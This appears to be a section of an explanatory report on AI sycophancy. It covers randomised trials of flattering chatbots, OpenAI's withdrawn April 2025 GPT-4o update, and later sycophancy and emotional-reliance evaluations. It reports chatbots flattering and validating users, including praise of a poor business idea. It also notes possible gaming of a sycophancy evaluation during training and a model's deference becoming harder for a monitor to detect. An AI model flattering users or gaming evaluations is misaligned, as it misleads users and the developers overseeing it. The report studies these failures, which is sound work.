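Regret answers the objection better, because the judgement is the user's own. People who wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition" were rejecting the chatbot's help by their own standards. But signs that users had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018% of the random conversations, or about 270 out of 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since few people have a reason to return and tell a chatbot that they regret what they did. If 30% of people who send an AI-written message regret it, and one in ten of those who regret it says so in the same conversation, regret will appear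 in the logs in only 3% of cases.

Regret can also be a poor guide to the quality of advice. Someone may regret a sensible message because the recipient reacted badly, or be glad of a reckless one that happened to work. People also regret messages they wrote without help, so a count of regrets needs a comparison group who received different advice or none.

False beliefs are harder to detect through regret, because most users who adopted one and acted on it kept believing it, so researchers need evidence about the facts. The charge of paternalism is weaker here, since whether the police are following someone, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's values. However, a transcript may not contain enough information to determine whether the belief is true.

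Later conduct is just as open to interpretation. People may return to a chatbot because it helped them or out of habit, and Twitter's users spent more time on a timeline they barely preferred. Conduct is more informative if the person has named a goal beforehand. If a user says they want to make peace with their sister, a researcher can check whether the two are on speaking terms a month later, using the user's measure of success rather than the researcher's own.

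### Trials over weeks and a survey over a year

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks, long enough to look for effects outside the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

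Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group's 5.70. The difference is as large as if about one person in five had answered one point lower.

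The effect is modest, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how understood people felt by other humans, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. On the fourth, people with the sycophantic chatbot came closer to preferring its advice to that of friends and family, but they didn't spend less time with others.

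In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer could therefore learn more by asking users why they approved. Because the three-week outcomes come from different people, the results can't show whether those who like sycophancy most are also those it harms.

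Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being. In the Luettgau trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice without becoming better off, so even acting on advice doesn't show that it helped. A lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot affected emotional well-being no differently from the neutral or challenging one.

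*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of AI for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people.

Nobody assigned these users to keep or give up their AI companions, so the causation could be reversed. Someone whose social life improves may also both feel better and lose interest in an AI companion. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and of the 439 who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The analysis includes a statistical correction for the dropouts, but any such correction depends on assumptions about how those who left differ from those who stayed.

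### Combining approval with a later judgement

A developer can compare users' approval with their later judgement and conduct by randomly assigning them to two versions of a chatbot, one more agreeable than the other. At the end of the conversation, each user says whether they approve of the advice. Two weeks later, the developer asks the same users what they did and whether they would want the same advice again.

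Suppose the agreeable version gets 84% approval at first and 66% later, and the other version gets 80% and 70%. The agreeable version leads by 4 percentage points in immediate approval but trails by 4 in the later judgement, so immediate approval overstates its advantage by 8 points. Luck after the advice should affect both groups equally on average, so it can't explain a systematic difference in regret between them.

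To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference in later judgements, the developer would need about 2,100 answers per version. If 40% of users reply, it would have to contact about 5,300 users per version. The comparison could still be biased if dissatisfied users of one version are less likely to reply than dissatisfied users of the other, so the developer should put extra effort into reaching a random sample of those who ignored the first request.

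Before the conversation starts, the chatbot can ask what the user hopes to achieve and whether they want it to make a decision for them or help them think it through. If the user asks for a decision and is still content with it two weeks later, the conversation counts as a success, even if a researcher would have left the decision to the user.

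## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, where the gap was inferred afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the default version of ChatGPT with one that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Nobody had measured the gap before the release, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode gives a figure for it. OpenAI and journalists inferred the gap afterwards from internal test results, employees' recollections and users' complaints.

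### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second and fuller account, lists changes to how the model used feedback, its memory of past conversations and recent data. One change was an additional reward in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

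The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of unearned praise. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

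OpenAI already had a written reference objective in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. As Fortune pointed out at the time, the Model Spec stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". But OpenAI had no pre-launch test of whether a new version met this standard.

### What each check showed before launch

One of the checks was an *A/B test*, in which a developer gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how the two groups respond.

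| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, choices between two replies, and usage | Favourable |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model's replies felt in use | Some testers found the behaviour slightly off |
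| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | No result |

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake.

The testers' unease was hard to weigh against an A/B test because it had not been quantified. OpenAI could have done this with little effort by having testers read the old and new versions' replies to the same 100 prompts, without knowing which was which, and mark the more flattering reply in each pair. If they had picked the new version at least 61 times, chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

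### What employees told journalists

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the A/B test preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

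OpenAI, by contrast, says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test. But if the team had identified the problem by name, OpenAI failed less at detecting it than at deciding which evidence to trust.

The previous version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI still returned to the March version, known as GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore understate the total sycophancy. If 5% of replies from a neutral version were sycophantic, 10% from GG and 20% from HH, the comparison would show an increase of 10 percentage points but omit the 5-point increase from the neutral version to GG.

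Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that OpenAI trained earlier versions of GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. The company called this "local user preference optimization". OpenAI was therefore already training on user approval before April, even if the thumbs reward was new. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Low (2025) reposted the full article on a blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

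The article also describes something close to a measured gap between approval and capability. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected in anonymous battles on LM Arena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. The article gives no scores, though, and tests of science and reasoning leave out much of what people use a chatbot for. A version could deserve more votes because it drafts better emails, for example, even if it did no better on those tests.

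### What OpenAI inferred about the cause

OpenAI measured how users responded to the update, but it inferred the cause of the sycophancy and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It believes that changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that user feedback amplified the shift, since users can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

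Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.4 points. The frank reply still leads by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training favours it, but testing each change separately would not reveal this.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account includes data that would let outsiders check its explanation.

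OpenAI could have tested it by training models with only the thumbs reward, only the other changes, both, or neither. Graders who didn't know which model was which would then mark replies to the same prompts for sycophancy. The results might look like this.

| Share of sycophantic replies | No thumbs reward | Thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other changes | 5% | 8% |
| With the other changes | 8% | 25% |

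Here the thumbs reward adds 3 points alone but 17 points when the other changes are present. Removing either the thumbs reward or the other changes from the full update would lower sycophancy from 25% to 8%, so blaming only one of them would be misleading. If the figure for the thumbs reward alone (top right) were 22% instead of 8%, the thumbs reward would be responsible for most of the increase.

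OpenAI would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same training process can produce different models. It could also vary the weight on thumbs ratings, as Meta did with hearts, to find out how much weight they can have before the model gets worse.

OpenAI could have measured the increase in sycophancy without any new training. The A/B test had already produced replies from both versions, so graders could have marked a random sample from each for sycophancy. With 500 replies per version, a rise from 10% to 25% would have had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Comparing those marks with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also have shown whether users approved of the sycophantic replies.

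### Why an A/B test scored by approval misses this fault

Random assignment lets an A/B test isolate the effect of an update, but it cannot correct the score the developer uses to compare versions. If users like a fault in the update, it registers as an improvement.

Suppose a new version flatters users in an extra 10% of conversations, which raises their approval of those conversations from 80% to 90%. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point. With about 25,000 ratings per version, the test has an 80% chance of detecting this rise, and more ratings would make the flattering version even more likely to win.

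Measuring how often people return has a similar weakness. OpenAI told the Times that it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use therefore can't be taken as a sign that someone is benefiting, although this isn't evidence that heavy use harmed people, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. In the randomised experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people also expected to reuse the sycophantic chatbot more.

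An average can also hide strong objections. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the A/B testers liked HH but that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. If the approval rate rose by 3 percentage points among 90% of users and fell by 15 points among the other 10%, average approval would still rise by 1.2 points. Irritation may also build up over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but realise after ten, or after seeing strangers post the same one online, that it means nothing.

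The remedy is to keep the random assignment and add a score that doesn't depend on approval, such as how well a sample of replies from each version follows the Model Spec. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to use approval. In the article that Low reposted, employees credit training on user signals with a large rise in daily users. In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top leaderboards such as LM Arena. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The article also reports that OpenAI had adjusted its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful.

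### OpenAI's measurements since the rollback

Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI published its own sycophancy scores in August 2025 in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040.

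OpenAI also graded random samples of replies from early A/B tests. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the fast version of GPT-5 gave 69% fewer sycophantic replies to free users and 75% fewer to paying users. These drops are fairly close to the 64% fall in the offline score. This kind of measurement would have helped in April, since it uses an A/B test without relying on users' approval.

These figures do not show how common sycophancy was. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The baseline was the GPT-4o in use at the time, so they also do not measure how sycophantic the withdrawn April update was.

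OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score. If that score and the evaluation made similar mistakes, training could have improved the evaluation result by exploiting them. OpenAI reports that people agreed with its factuality grader 75% of the time, but gives no such comparison for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, says removing obvious flattery is a large improvement in the short term but warns that it could eventually leave a subtler and more dangerous kind.

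Later system cards have regularly included a related measure, *emotional reliance*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card defines this as output related to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Newer versions of the test use long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy.

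| Model | Replies within policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

Progress has been uneven. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than Sol on this test. Emotional reliance differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging attachment. The table of contents of the GPT-5.6 card lists no separate sycophancy evaluation.

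One test in that card relates to sycophancy indirectly. It measures how well a second model can detect deference to a user, but not how often deference occurs. The user suggests an answer to a moral question, and the second model reads the chatbot's reasoning to judge whether the suggestion influenced its conclusion. Explicit mentions of such influence were less common in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, which made the influence harder to detect.

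OpenAI now also replays past conversations with a new model before release. The new model rewrites the last reply, and an automatic grader labels the result for unwanted behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a trial with GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Such a test could reveal the problem with an update like the one in April if a label covered sycophancy. But because the new model rewrites only the last reply, the test can't show how a conversation would have developed if that model had taken part from the start.

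GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in outside tests that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, although these tests examined mental health rather than sycophancy. Common Sense Media (a child-advocacy group) and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT group found significant improvement in simulated crises but weaker replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

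Many users disliked the change, finding GPT-5 colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, another Wall Street Journal report, published in To Vima, describes OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with it each day. The complaints about GPT-5 don't establish either that it was worse or that users missed only the flattery. A model can become less sycophantic and also less pleasant or helpful in ways that matter to people.

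### What approval data can still catch

User feedback can still be useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the April update. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such feedback can also help fix faults that an LLM judge misses.

Complaints are also useful for building tests. For its GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors, then checked whether newer models repeated those errors or made others. Sol repeated them significantly less often than GPT-5.5, and Astra less often than Sol. OpenAI used the complaints to find difficult cases but scored the models on factual accuracy. Such a collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so it can't replace a random audit.
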